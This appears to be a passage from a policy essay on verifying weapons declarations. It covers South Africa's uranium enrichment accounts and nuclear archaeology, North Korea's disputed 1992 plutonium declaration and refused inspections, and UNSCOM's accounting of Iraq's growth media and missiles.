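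On its own, this balance was almost useless for detecting the omissions that mattered. If inspectors raised an alarm only when a shortfall exceeded two standard deviations, a state with accounts like these could hide 100 kg of uranium-235, enough for two cores, with about a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. The chance would be about 2% if the state had hidden nothing. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the state would have to hide about 960 kg, more than the pilot plant ever made.

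Detecting a single significant quantity 95% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would require measuring the tails' average content with a standard deviation of about 0.002 percentage points, some 35 times smaller than the AEC's figure. Laboratory instruments are precise enough. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, puts the error of a good mass spectrometer at between one part in a thousand and one part in ten thousand. Getting representative samples from hundreds of layered cylinders would be harder. The AEC had offered to measure the tails more accurately, and Cochran urged the United States to consider accepting the offer.

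The equations also assume that the plant lost no uranium. Enriched uranium that stuck to equipment or reacted inside the plant would never have reached the HEU store, so ignoring these losses makes HEU appear to be missing even if none was concealed. This is one reason records of shutdowns and clean-up could reduce the discrepancy without new measurements of the tails.

### What plant capacity added

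The IAEA's separate estimate of how much HEU the plant could have produced did not depend on an accurate figure for the tails. A plant's capacity to separate isotopes is usually given in separative work units (SWU) per year. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, puts the pilot plant's capacity at 10,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough to produce 60 to 90 kg of 93%-enriched uranium annually. Over about nine and a half years of HEU production, the output would contain 535 to 800 kg of uranium-235.

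The 677 kg in Albright's accounts is near the middle of this range, so the range allows for about 120 kg of undeclared uranium-235, while the balance alone allows for 620 kg. But outside estimates of capacity may draw on South Africa's production figures, in which case their agreement with the accounts is only weak evidence that the accounts are complete. The IAEA's day-by-day estimate was less affected by this problem, but the agency gave no margin of error for it.

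Sharp uses 10% as a reasonable uncertainty for a plant's capacity, but warns that inspectors probably could not achieve this using only data a state cannot falsify. He calculates that this margin would have let South Africa hide about 5 kg of HEU a year for seven years, well short of the 55 kg in a core. His estimate seems too optimistic, because it counts only the HEU for the seven cores. Ten per cent of everything the plant made is about 68 kg of uranium-235, enough for 1.4 cores.

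So even a good capacity estimate could not have ruled out one hidden core. The estimate did make a reserve of five or ten cores very implausible, which the balance could not do. The IAEA needed ARMSCOR's records to account for individual cores.

### Nuclear archaeology

Both the capacity estimate and the audit relied on the plant operators' own records. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed checking such records against physical traces of past production. His method for enrichment plants uses uranium-234, a rare isotope that enrichment concentrates even more strongly than uranium-235 because it is lighter. The more stages a plant has above the feed point, the more uranium-234 it removes from the tails. For tails with 0.3% uranium-235, Fetter calculates a uranium-234 content of about 13.8 parts per million if the product was 3% reactor fuel, and 12.6 if it was 90% HEU. If a state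 had made HEU but declared only reactor fuel, its tails would therefore contain less uranium-234 than its declaration implied.

The uranium-234 content of natural uranium can vary by more than 10%, which is larger than this difference. Sharp tested the effect of this variation by simulating tails from producing uranium enriched to 4% and 93%. Inspectors who did not know the source of the feed would misclassify about a quarter of the possible cases of each kind using the wide natural range in one standard reference, but none using a narrower range based on later samples from many mines.

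South Africa's accounts would have been fairly hard to verify because the enrichment plant's feed came from abroad as well as from many domestic mines. The IAEA also notes that the plant ran on depleted uranium for a short period. Inspectors could have reduced the uncertainty by measuring samples of the highly enriched uranium, if they could match them to the right tails (the depleted uranium left over from enrichment).

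Inspectors can also date tails, because enrichment leaves uranium nearly free of its decay products, which then build up at a known rate. Sharp estimates that inspectors could date 20-year-old material to within about a week if they could extract a sample containing the decay products. If a state hid the tails from an undeclared production run, there would then be a gap in the dates of the remaining tails.

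He works through how a plant like South Africa's might conceal one core, roughly a year's output:

- The state could hide about 30 tonnes of tails and claim that the plant had been idle. It would then have to falsify the feed and electricity records for the whole year.
- It could claim to have made reactor fuel instead, but would have to explain why several tonnes of that fuel were missing.
- It could disguise the tails by mixing in others with more uranium-234. The mixture would probably give a misleading date, and there would be too much of it.
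- It could under-report production by a seventh in each of seven years and remove a seventh of each year's tails. Sharp considers this perhaps the hardest scheme to detect.

These checks make a false history harder to construct, but they do not always identify the true one. For example, if a plant withdraws HEU and reactor fuel at the same time, its tails have an intermediate composition. Fetter says inspectors could then confirm that the tails matched the declared history, but other histories might match too.

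The method also works only if the tails still exist. The United States has re-enriched more than half of the relevant tails from its plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It also planned to convert its remaining stock to oxide, which would make dating very difficult.

For plutonium, Fetter proposed estimating how much a reactor had made by measuring long-lived radioactive isotopes in its permanent parts. These isotopes form when trace elements in the graphite or steel absorb neutrons. He looked for ones that last at least 100 years, do not escape as gas, and cannot be confused with natural material or contamination from the fuel. The most useful were calcium-41 and nickel-59 in graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 in steel. For small exposures, their concentration is nearly proportional to the total number of neutrons that passed through. Measurements at several dozen points, combined with a computer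 model of the reactor, would give the plutonium estimate.

Sharp reports that researchers have since applied this technique successfully in a test case. Fetter expected it to be accurate to about 10% if inspectors also had the reactor's design and operating records. The method cannot distinguish neutrons that made plutonium from neutrons that made tritium, a form of hydrogen that some weapons use. For a reactor that had produced 100 kg of plutonium, a 10% error is 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

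## North Korea, 1992 to 1994: plutonium samples and refused inspections

North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992, six months after South Africa sent its own. By July inspectors had found signs that North Korea's report was wrong. They had hardly any production records of the kind South Africa had handed over, so they relied on laboratory analysis of plutonium and waste from the plant where North Korea had separated the plutonium. The analysis showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not how much more, and North Korea refused the inspections that might have determined the amount.

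### The declaration of 4 May 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Until then, the IAEA officially knew only of a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union and a critical assembly, a device for studying chain reactions. In its initial report, North Korea also declared a reactor it had built itself, a fuel plant, two larger reactors under construction, and a building it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

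Most of these were at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The home-built reactor had been running since 1986. North Korea described it by its electrical output of 5 megawatts, but plutonium production depends on heat output, which *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts at about 25 megawatts. Albright calculates that the reactor could make at most about 6.6 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year.

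North Korea said it had separated plutonium at the Radiochemical Laboratory only once, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from this reactor. The usual figure is 100 grams. According to Albright, North Korea declared that it had recovered about 90 grams and lost 40 grams to waste and equipment. It also told the IAEA that it had separated a few grams from research reactor fuel in 1975. The declared stock was therefore about 1% of a significant quantity.

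The plant, 180 metres long and six storeys high, was far too large for such a small amount. Blix, who visited in May 1992, said he would have no doubt calling it a reprocessing plant if it were complete. North Korean officials told him they had gone straight from the 1975 experiment to a plant of this size without building a pilot plant, but some Western officials suspected there was a hidden one. The plant's size does not show that the declaration was false, because spent fuel from this type of reactor corrodes in storage and usually has to be reprocessed, and North Korea was building two much bigger reactors of the same type.

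North Korea cooperated well at first. It invited the IAEA to visit any site in the country, declared or not, and let inspectors wipe surfaces inside the plant to collect traces of material. When inspectors asked for highly radioactive waste, the technicians had to improvise a way to reach it, and some received excessive doses of radiation, according to officials. Former IAEA staff in the PNNL conversations believe that North Korea agreed to the wipe samples because it did not know what they could reveal. The agency had just acquired the technique for its work in Iraq.

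### Dating plutonium by its americium

The samples contradicted North Korea's declaration about when it had separated plutonium, which fuel the plutonium came from, and how heavily that fuel had been irradiated.

The dates came mainly from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled freshly purified plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241 (less than 0.5% in this case), which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate.

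After t years, a fraction e^(−λt) of the plutonium-241 is left, where λ is ln 2 ÷ 14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. The rest has become americium, whose half-life of more than 400 years is long enough to ignore here. So:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ e^(−λt) = e^(λt) − 1

For samples that a laboratory analysed in mid-1992, this gives:

| Year of separation | Age in years | Americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 |
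|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1990 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1989 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 1975 | 17 | 1.28 |

If North Korea had run a single campaign in 1990, every sample from the glove boxes should have had a ratio near 0.10. The IAEA's results instead indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A sample that mixes plutonium from several campaigns can give a misleading result. Equal parts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would have a combined ratio of 0.10, the same as material from 1990, so a bulk measurement could have supported the false declaration. The IAEA's technique avoids much of this problem because it analyzes particles as light as a few millionths of a billionth of a gram.

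Cleaning is another possible explanation for the inconsistent results, but an unlikely one. North Korean workers had washed the glove boxes with solvents, which might remove plutonium and americium at different rates. For plutonium from 1990 to look as if it came from 1989, the solvent would have had to remove about a third of the plutonium and leave all the americium. Albright reports that the IAEA also took samples from nearby areas where workers had never used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

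An error in the half-life would not make the declaration consistent with the samples either, because it would change every age by the same proportion, and one campaign could not account for three different ages. Albright's worked example uses an older half-life of 13.2 years, which makes every age about 8% shorter, so three-year-old plutonium would appear about three months younger.

### Matching the plutonium to the waste

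The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The proportion of plutonium-240 therefore shows how much irradiation the fuel received. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically, which does not change this proportion, so it should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel.

Albright reports that plutonium left in North Korea's waste and glove boxes contained a different fraction of plutonium-240 from the plutonium that North Korea presented as its product. Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that the product and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). He argued that there should be two more gloves, because the declared waste implied some plutonium that inspectors had not seen, and the declared plutonium implied some waste that they had not seen.

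The plutonium also had the wrong composition for the fuel that North Korea said it came from. Engineers measure irradiation as burn-up, the megawatt-days of heat produced per tonne of fuel. The IAEA calculated a higher burn-up than North Korea had stated. Fuel with a higher burn-up contains more plutonium, so even the declared rods should have yielded more than North Korea reported.

### Why the samples could not show how much was missing

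The americium results showed several reprocessing campaigns, and the plutonium-240 results showed that North Korea had processed more than one batch of fuel. Neither showed how many rods had gone through the plant, because both were ratios, which are the same for a milligram of plutonium as for a kilogram. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not determine whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

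The burn-up results could not settle this either. Albright estimates that the declared 130 grams of plutonium came from about 70 rods, roughly 1% of the reactor's fuel. If North Korea had reported only half the rods' actual burn-up, the rods would have contained another 130 grams, far too little for a bomb. A kilogram could be missing only if North Korea had also processed many more rods.

IAEA inspectors considered two explanations, both consistent with the samples. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet-supplied research reactor than it declared, which would add a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have taken additional rods from the larger reactor, which could add several kilograms.

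A plutonium balance, which compares the plutonium the reactor had made with what was still in its fuel, could in principle have decided between them. But the amount made depends on the reactor's power and how long it ran. A 25-megawatt reactor that runs for an extra 10% of an eight-year period makes another 6.6 kg of plutonium, under Albright's formula of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. Inspectors whose estimate of the running time was off by ten percentage points could therefore have missed most of a significant quantity. American intelligence agencies did not know the reactor's precise power in its early years, and North Korea supplied few operating records.

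### North Korea's explanations

North Korea denied that it had separated any more plutonium. It said the waste did not match because waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with waste from 1990. Such mixing could change the plutonium-240 content of a waste tank, but the experiment produced only a few grams, so its waste should have had a limited effect on a tank that received much of the 40 grams lost in 1990.

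The 1975 experiment explains the glove boxes even less well, because they belonged to a plant that North Korea began building around 1987. Plutonium purified in 1975 would also have had an americium ratio near 1.3 by 1992, about eight times the ratio for plutonium purified in 1989.

North Korea explained the burn-up by saying that the IAEA had not allowed properly for differences between rods. This is more plausible, because rods near the centre of such a reactor can receive several times as much irradiation as those near the edge. North Korean officials added that the arrangement of the control rods had reduced the irradiation on one side of the reactor in its first years. If this was true, a calculation based on an average rod could be badly wrong for 70 damaged ones. But North Korea gave the IAEA no operating records to support the claim.

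Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials accepted that a few inconsistencies might have innocent explanations if North Korea's account of the reactor was right. That account would not explain the glove-box measurements, which are the strongest evidence that the declaration was wrong. They would still be the strongest evidence even if North Korea was right about both the old waste and the uneven irradiation.

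### The two camouflaged sites

Undeclared waste would have helped to establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The total quantity of radioactive material in a full set of waste tanks increases with the amount of fuel processed, unlike a ratio in a wipe sample. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would have left 18 cubic metres, while 10 kg would have left 2,000.

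In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two places at Yongbyon that the agency suspected were connected with waste. The officials visited the first on 11 September and decided it had nothing to do with nuclear work. The second, which they visited on 14 September, was a building under military control near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw only some military equipment. They had not brought anything that could detect a basement.

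A member state, which Fischer identifies as the United States, then supplied satellite pictures from different stages of the building's construction. The early pictures showed two storeys, and later ones showed the lower storey hidden by soil piled around it. Albright describes a building about 50 metres long, some 150 metres from the laboratory, with two trenches between them that might have contained pipes. These details suggested that the basement held tanks for reprocessing waste.

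The pictures also revealed an outdoor site that the officials had not visited. Its pattern of round and square holes in concrete resembled that of waste stores beside other Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors knew well. Someone had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. A declared waste store nearby was new and had hardly been used.

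Accounts differ on when North Korea hid this site. An American official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began in May 1992. Blix told the Security Council that North Korea covered and landscaped the outdoor site that autumn. If Blix was right, the work came after the first inconsistencies emerged, which makes it more likely that North Korea was reacting to the IAEA's questions.

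The images were strong evidence that the two places were waste sites, but they could not show what kind of waste was there, so the IAEA needed samples from both. The outdoor site might have contained only waste from the research reactor, which had been operating for years before the plutonium programme. The building beside the laboratory was more relevant to the missing plutonium.

### The demand for a special inspection

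The IAEA first tried to avoid a formal demand. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, Blix asked to revisit the building and take samples under North Korea's standing invitation. The North Korean minister replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit but did not refuse outright. Neither later messages nor a senior IAEA team's visit to Pyongyang in January 1993 brought agreement.

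The agency made its formal request on 9 February. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the legal basis. Article 73 of North Korea's safeguards agreement contained the model text's provision for special inspections. Article 77 required the two sides to consult and let inspectors obtain access to additional places "in agreement with" the state. If the state disagreed, Article 18 let the IAEA's Board decide that access was "essential and urgent" and call on the government to grant it without delay.

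The Board did this on 25 February, after seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session. But the agreement gave the IAEA no way to enter a building against the government's will. The Board could find North Korea in breach and report it to the Security Council, which would have to decide what to do.

North Korea said the sites were military and had no connection with nuclear work, and it objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. It saw the proposed inspections as an attempt to confirm the results of espionage and feared they would set a precedent for inspecting other military sites.

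These concerns had some basis. The pictures came from a country that had been in conflict with North Korea for decades, and there were not yet comparable commercial images to check them against. A state might also refuse to let inspectors into a genuinely military building to keep its contents secret, and it could raise the same objection about a suspected AI site.

However, the IAEA also had its own samples, which had cast doubt on the declaration before it saw the most revealing images. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples, and said it was interested only in the space under the building's floor. North Korea's refusal of these terms makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it does not show how much plutonium was missing.

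On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. It blamed American nuclear threats and said the IAEA was not impartial. On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect.

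This was the IAEA's first attempt to carry out a special inspection at an undeclared site. The agency obtained no samples from either site, but Fischer counts the attempt as a partial success because the Board confirmed that the agency had the right to make such inspections and could use national intelligence to decide where. He also calls the procedure "very confrontational".

### The unloading of the reactor

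The reactor's fuel offered another way to estimate the missing plutonium. North Korea said the fuel was the original load from 1986, apart from the damaged rods. American officials suspected that North Korea had replaced much of the fuel during a long shutdown in 1989 and reprocessed the rods it removed. If so, many of the rods in the reactor in 1994 were only about five years old.

The reactor contained about 7,700 rods, stacked in 812 channels. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred from known positions, keep them apart and seal them for later measurement. It had told North Korea in February 1993 that this would be essential when the reactor was unloaded.

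The positions mattered because a rod's burn-up depends on its place in the reactor as well as its age. Suppose a rod in one position gains 80 megawatt-days per tonne each year, and a rod closer to the edge gains 50. A replacement rod that spent five years in the first position would reach a burn-up of 400, and so would an original rod that spent eight years in the second. An inspector who found both in a storage pond could not tell which was the replacement. If the inspector knew their positions, a pattern of unexpectedly low burn-up would show where North Korea had replaced fuel. It would also indicate how many rods were missing, and therefore roughly how much plutonium North Korea could have extracted from them.

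On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had started unloading fuel rods from the reactor. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) gives the actual start as 7 May. North Korea let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but not select rods. It proposed that they sample rods from the storage pond afterwards. The IAEA rejected this because nobody would know where in the reactor those rods had been.

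North Korea had said the work would take two months, but it went much faster. Officials told Albright that the country was using a new unloading machine and working around the clock. By 27 May almost half the fuel was out. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* reported that Blix had warned the United Nations that the chance to select rods would disappear "within days", and that the agency would then be unable to verify how much plutonium the country had produced.

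The Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the possibility of measuring the fuel. The IAEA offered three ways to continue the work while preserving the remaining evidence. It saw no technical or safety reason to refuse them, but North Korea accepted none. In early June, Blix reported that the opportunity to measure the fuel had been lost. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the situation as irreversible.

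The rods still existed, and inspectors could have measured how much plutonium they contained, but the total would not have shown whether they were the original load. Albright's best estimate of that total was 25 kg, give or take about 30%. On his figures, the reactor would have needed to run at full power for about 40% of the time since 1986 to make this much in an original load, or about 65% of the time since 1989 to make it in a replacement load. Either was possible for a reactor that had started badly and improved later.

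The waste sites and the reactor's graphite could still have supplied evidence. Fetter's graphite method estimates how much plutonium a reactor has made over its whole life without relying on the fuel. If this reactor had made 35 kg by 1994, a 10% error would be 3.5 kg. Inspectors who also accurately measured the 25 kg in the spent fuel could probably have told whether 10 kg or 100 grams was missing. But they would have needed samples from inside the reactor, and North Korea refused to allow sampling there in the years that followed.

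### Estimates of one or two bombs

In 1993 the CIA indicated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two nuclear weapons. Albright's 1994 estimate was in the same range, and it shows how much such estimates depended on assumptions about the 1989 shutdown.

Les Aspin, the American defence secretary, had said publicly that the shutdown lasted 100 days. Another official told Albright that it was closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and calculated that North Korea could have replaced between half and two-thirds of the fuel in that time with one unloading machine, or all of it with two. He therefore assumed that North Korea had removed between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel.

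The plutonium in the IAEA's samples was about 2.25% to 2.5% plutonium-240, which corresponds to a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne and roughly 0.28 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel. At that concentration, the fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. After a 10% loss in reprocessing, North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kg, or 0.8 to 1.6 significant quantities.

These figures describe how much plutonium North Korea could have separated if it removed at least half its fuel during the shutdown, but they do not show that it did so. Albright treats the declared 100 grams as the lower bound and calls 7 to 14 kg in the removed fuel the most credible upper-bound estimate. He also suspects that the estimates of the time were high because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated North Korea's plutonium. The range spans a factor of more than a hundred. The laboratory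 results established only that the declaration was wrong, and nearly all the evidence for the upper end came from intelligence about the shutdown.

### What the Agreed Framework postponed

By June 1994 the United States was seeking sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and negotiations after his visit produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, reprocessing plant and related facilities, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would provide two modern power reactors.

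The agreement put off the dispute about the past. North Korea would let the IAEA verify the initial report only when a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of its main nuclear components. Fischer writes that people expected reaching that stage to take at least five to seven years. He concludes that the United States had decided it could accept uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation. This was a reasonable priority, because the 25 kg in the spent fuel was at least twice as much as Albright thought the country might have hidden.

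The delay made North Korea's past activities harder to check. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea would not let them take samples or make some other measurements at the frozen facilities. They also had no authority to investigate undeclared sites elsewhere in the country until the reactor project had advanced far enough (Carlson 2020, *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*). The inspectors could tell whether North Korea was operating the frozen plants, but this did not help them reconstruct what it had done before 1992.

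The IAEA tried to preserve the information it would need to check North Korea's initial declaration, but its *Implementation of the agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1996) reports no progress in talks on the matter. Seventeen rounds of technical talks failed to resolve any of the main issues. In September 2000 the IAEA calculated that verification would take three to four years, even with full cooperation. Since the first main components for the new reactors were due in mid-2005, inspectors needed to start by about 2001 or 2002 to avoid delaying the project, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work.

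In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium stopped supplying fuel oil under the agreement, and in December North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) states that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT was taking effect. The alleged enrichment programme raised a second question about undeclared nuclear material, which evidence about the plutonium could not have resolved.

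### The 2008 records and the IAEA's view from outside

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The following year, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it agreed to shut down Yongbyon again and readmit IAEA staff. The agency's role was even narrower than before. It included monitoring the closed facilities but not accounting for or verifying nuclear material.

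In May 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. In June it gave China, which chaired the talks, a declaration of its plutonium. The records could have been very valuable because they covered the 1989 shutdown and all the disputed campaigns. Inspectors had used similar records to reconstruct South Africa's enrichment day by day, but they had also been able to date those papers and compare them with samples. The talks with North Korea broke down in December 2008 because the parties could not agree on how to verify the declaration, and sampling was one of the main points in dispute. Without samples to compare with the records, inspectors could check only whether North Korea's account was consistent with itself.

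Carlson notes that the parties had expected the shutdown to lead to a complete declaration of all North Korea's nuclear programmes, but that it never did. In April 2009 North Korea ended its cooperation and the IAEA staff left. The agency wrote in 2011 that it had been unable to carry out any verification in the country since then.

The agency still monitors the programme from outside the country. On 28 August 2026 it reported a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (2026), the agency identified the two-storey building by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. According to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026), the agency also reported indications that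 an annex to another enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, began operating in January.

Pictures like these can show that a plant exists and sometimes that it is working, but not how much uranium it has enriched or whether there are other plants that the government has not photographed. In April 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that North Korea had an estimated "few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). The plutonium in dispute in 1992 would have been enough for one or two warheads.

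## Iraq and Syria: what was learned after the governments fell

Nobody can yet say how much plutonium North Korea left out in 1992, because the government that wrote the declaration still controls the sites. Inspectors also did not believe declarations from Iraq and Syria, but Iraq's government fell in 2003 and Syria's in December 2024. Investigators could then search freely and compare what they found with what inspectors had suspected. In Iraq, inspectors had exposed a false declaration in 1995, partly by comparing imports with civilian needs. In 2003, gaps in Iraq's accounts helped persuade several governments, wrongly, that it had stockpiles of weapons.

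After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and to destroy them under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had biological weapons, only a military research programme that employed ten people and produced ten papers.

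### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Producing bacteria in bulk requires a large supply of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which bacteria multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. UNSCOM compared Iraq's purchases with this civilian need in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 10 April. A state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

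Iraq said that the agency had bought the media for the Ministry of Health and had made a one-off mistake about quantities and packaging. UNSCOM found that almost nothing about the purchase fitted this explanation. Diagnostic laboratories normally receive media in packs of up to 1 kg, because it spoils quickly once opened, but these media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The agency had bought only a few types, which were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but were not the ones hospitals used most. UNSCOM also had information that Iraq had bought more in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the ministry kept buying its usual small quantities, including a few kilograms of two media only months after the agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same media.

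About 22 tonnes of the media were still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. Hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. No one had tried to resupply the hospitals that lost their supplies, although tonnes of the same media were available. Iraq presented documents to prove that a Ministry of Health store had received the media, but later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

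UNSCOM did not state where it got the 39-tonne figure, and Iraq had acknowledged the purchase by April 1995. But UNSCOM had been asking the governments of Iraq's former suppliers for information. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM drew on data from supporting governments when it tried to compile a balance of growth media in autumn 1994.

Suppliers contradicted Iraq on two other points. Iraq denied trying to order virulent strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed that it had tried. Iraq also denied ordering an elaborate air filtration system for the laboratories at Al Hakam, which it described as an animal feed plant, but the potential supplier's information showed that it had.

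A buyer can't easily alter records like these, because someone else keeps them in another country. But they are less reliable about where the goods went. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, it supplied a certificate naming a different site and organisation as the user. Inspectors relying on the seller's records would have counted the fermenter correctly but looked for it in the wrong place. Chip makers' sales records could have the same weakness.

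The growth media showed that Iraq's account was false, but not what Iraq had done with the missing 17 tonnes. UNSCOM had found no weapon, and it wrote only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological agents. Iraq's equipment purchases strengthened the case. It had bought four machines that could fill munitions and a dryer that could make particles of 1 to 10 microns, a size suitable for spreading a biological agent but not for the pesticide that Iraq said it had planned to make.

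### What Iraq admitted in 1995

On 1 July 1995 Iraq acknowledged in a short oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced large quantities of two agents. It denied putting them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August. UNSCOM wrote in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 11 October that it had strongly suspected Iraq of manipulating the new figures for production and media use to account for the missing growth media. Inspectors risk this kind of manipulation when they reveal a discrepancy, because the state then knows what total its next account has to reach.

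On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding information and withdrew the declaration it had just submitted, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. On 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It later said it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer.

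Three days after the admission, UNSCOM's chairman was about to leave for the airfield when an Iraqi general asked him to stop at a farm that the general said had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the UNSCOM team found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed all such papers.

The imports were probably a major reason Iraq ended its denial in July, although Iraq also hoped an admission would help get sanctions lifted. But the imports did not reveal the bombs and warheads, which Iraq admitted only after the defection.

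The defection also showed that UNSCOM had been too trusting about other weapons. According to a summary of the time, *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, it had reported on 20 June that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest that Iraq was trying to hide weapons. By October it knew that Iraq had secretly made missile engines and had hidden the extent of its work on VX, a nerve agent. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM conceded that its earlier favourable conclusions had generally been based on accepting Iraq's declarations at face value.

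### Why the missiles nearly balanced

UNSCOM's most successful balance was for the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. The 1999 letter gives these figures:

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some firings |
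| Used in tests, 1985 to 1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some firings |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision in 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone in 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |
| Total | 819 | The supplier's delivery data |

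As far as UNSCOM could establish, all the imported missiles came from one supplier. That supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other parts, so UNSCOM did not have to rely on Iraq for the total. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up and analysed the remains of the missiles that Iraq had destroyed on its own. UNSCOM's members concluded in November 1997 that 817 of the 819 imported missiles had been "effectively accounted for".

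Iraq had deliberately falsified an earlier version of this account. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles on its own, but UNSCOM later established that the number was 83. Iraq had apparently added the other six to cover undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. A false claim of destruction can therefore conceal an item just as an omission can, unless inspectors can check the claim against other evidence. UNSCOM found no remains of seven missiles that Iraq had built itself, so it could not verify what had happened to them.

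UNSCOM could not draw up a similar balance for biological agents, writing in 1999 that there was "no firm basis for either side". Iraq had produced the agents at home, so no supplier knew the total, and had destroyed them in a way that left almost nothing to count. Iraq said the order to destroy them was given orally in May or June 1991, but none of its representatives could remember the date. Workers had added chemicals to the stored agent, emptied it into Al Hakam's septic tank and eventually dumped it on the site. Inspectors found live anthrax there, which supported Iraq's claim that it had disposed of some, but they could not tell how much.

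South Africa had also dismantled its weapons before inspectors arrived. But it had kept the highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could weigh, whereas Iraq had destroyed its weapons material.

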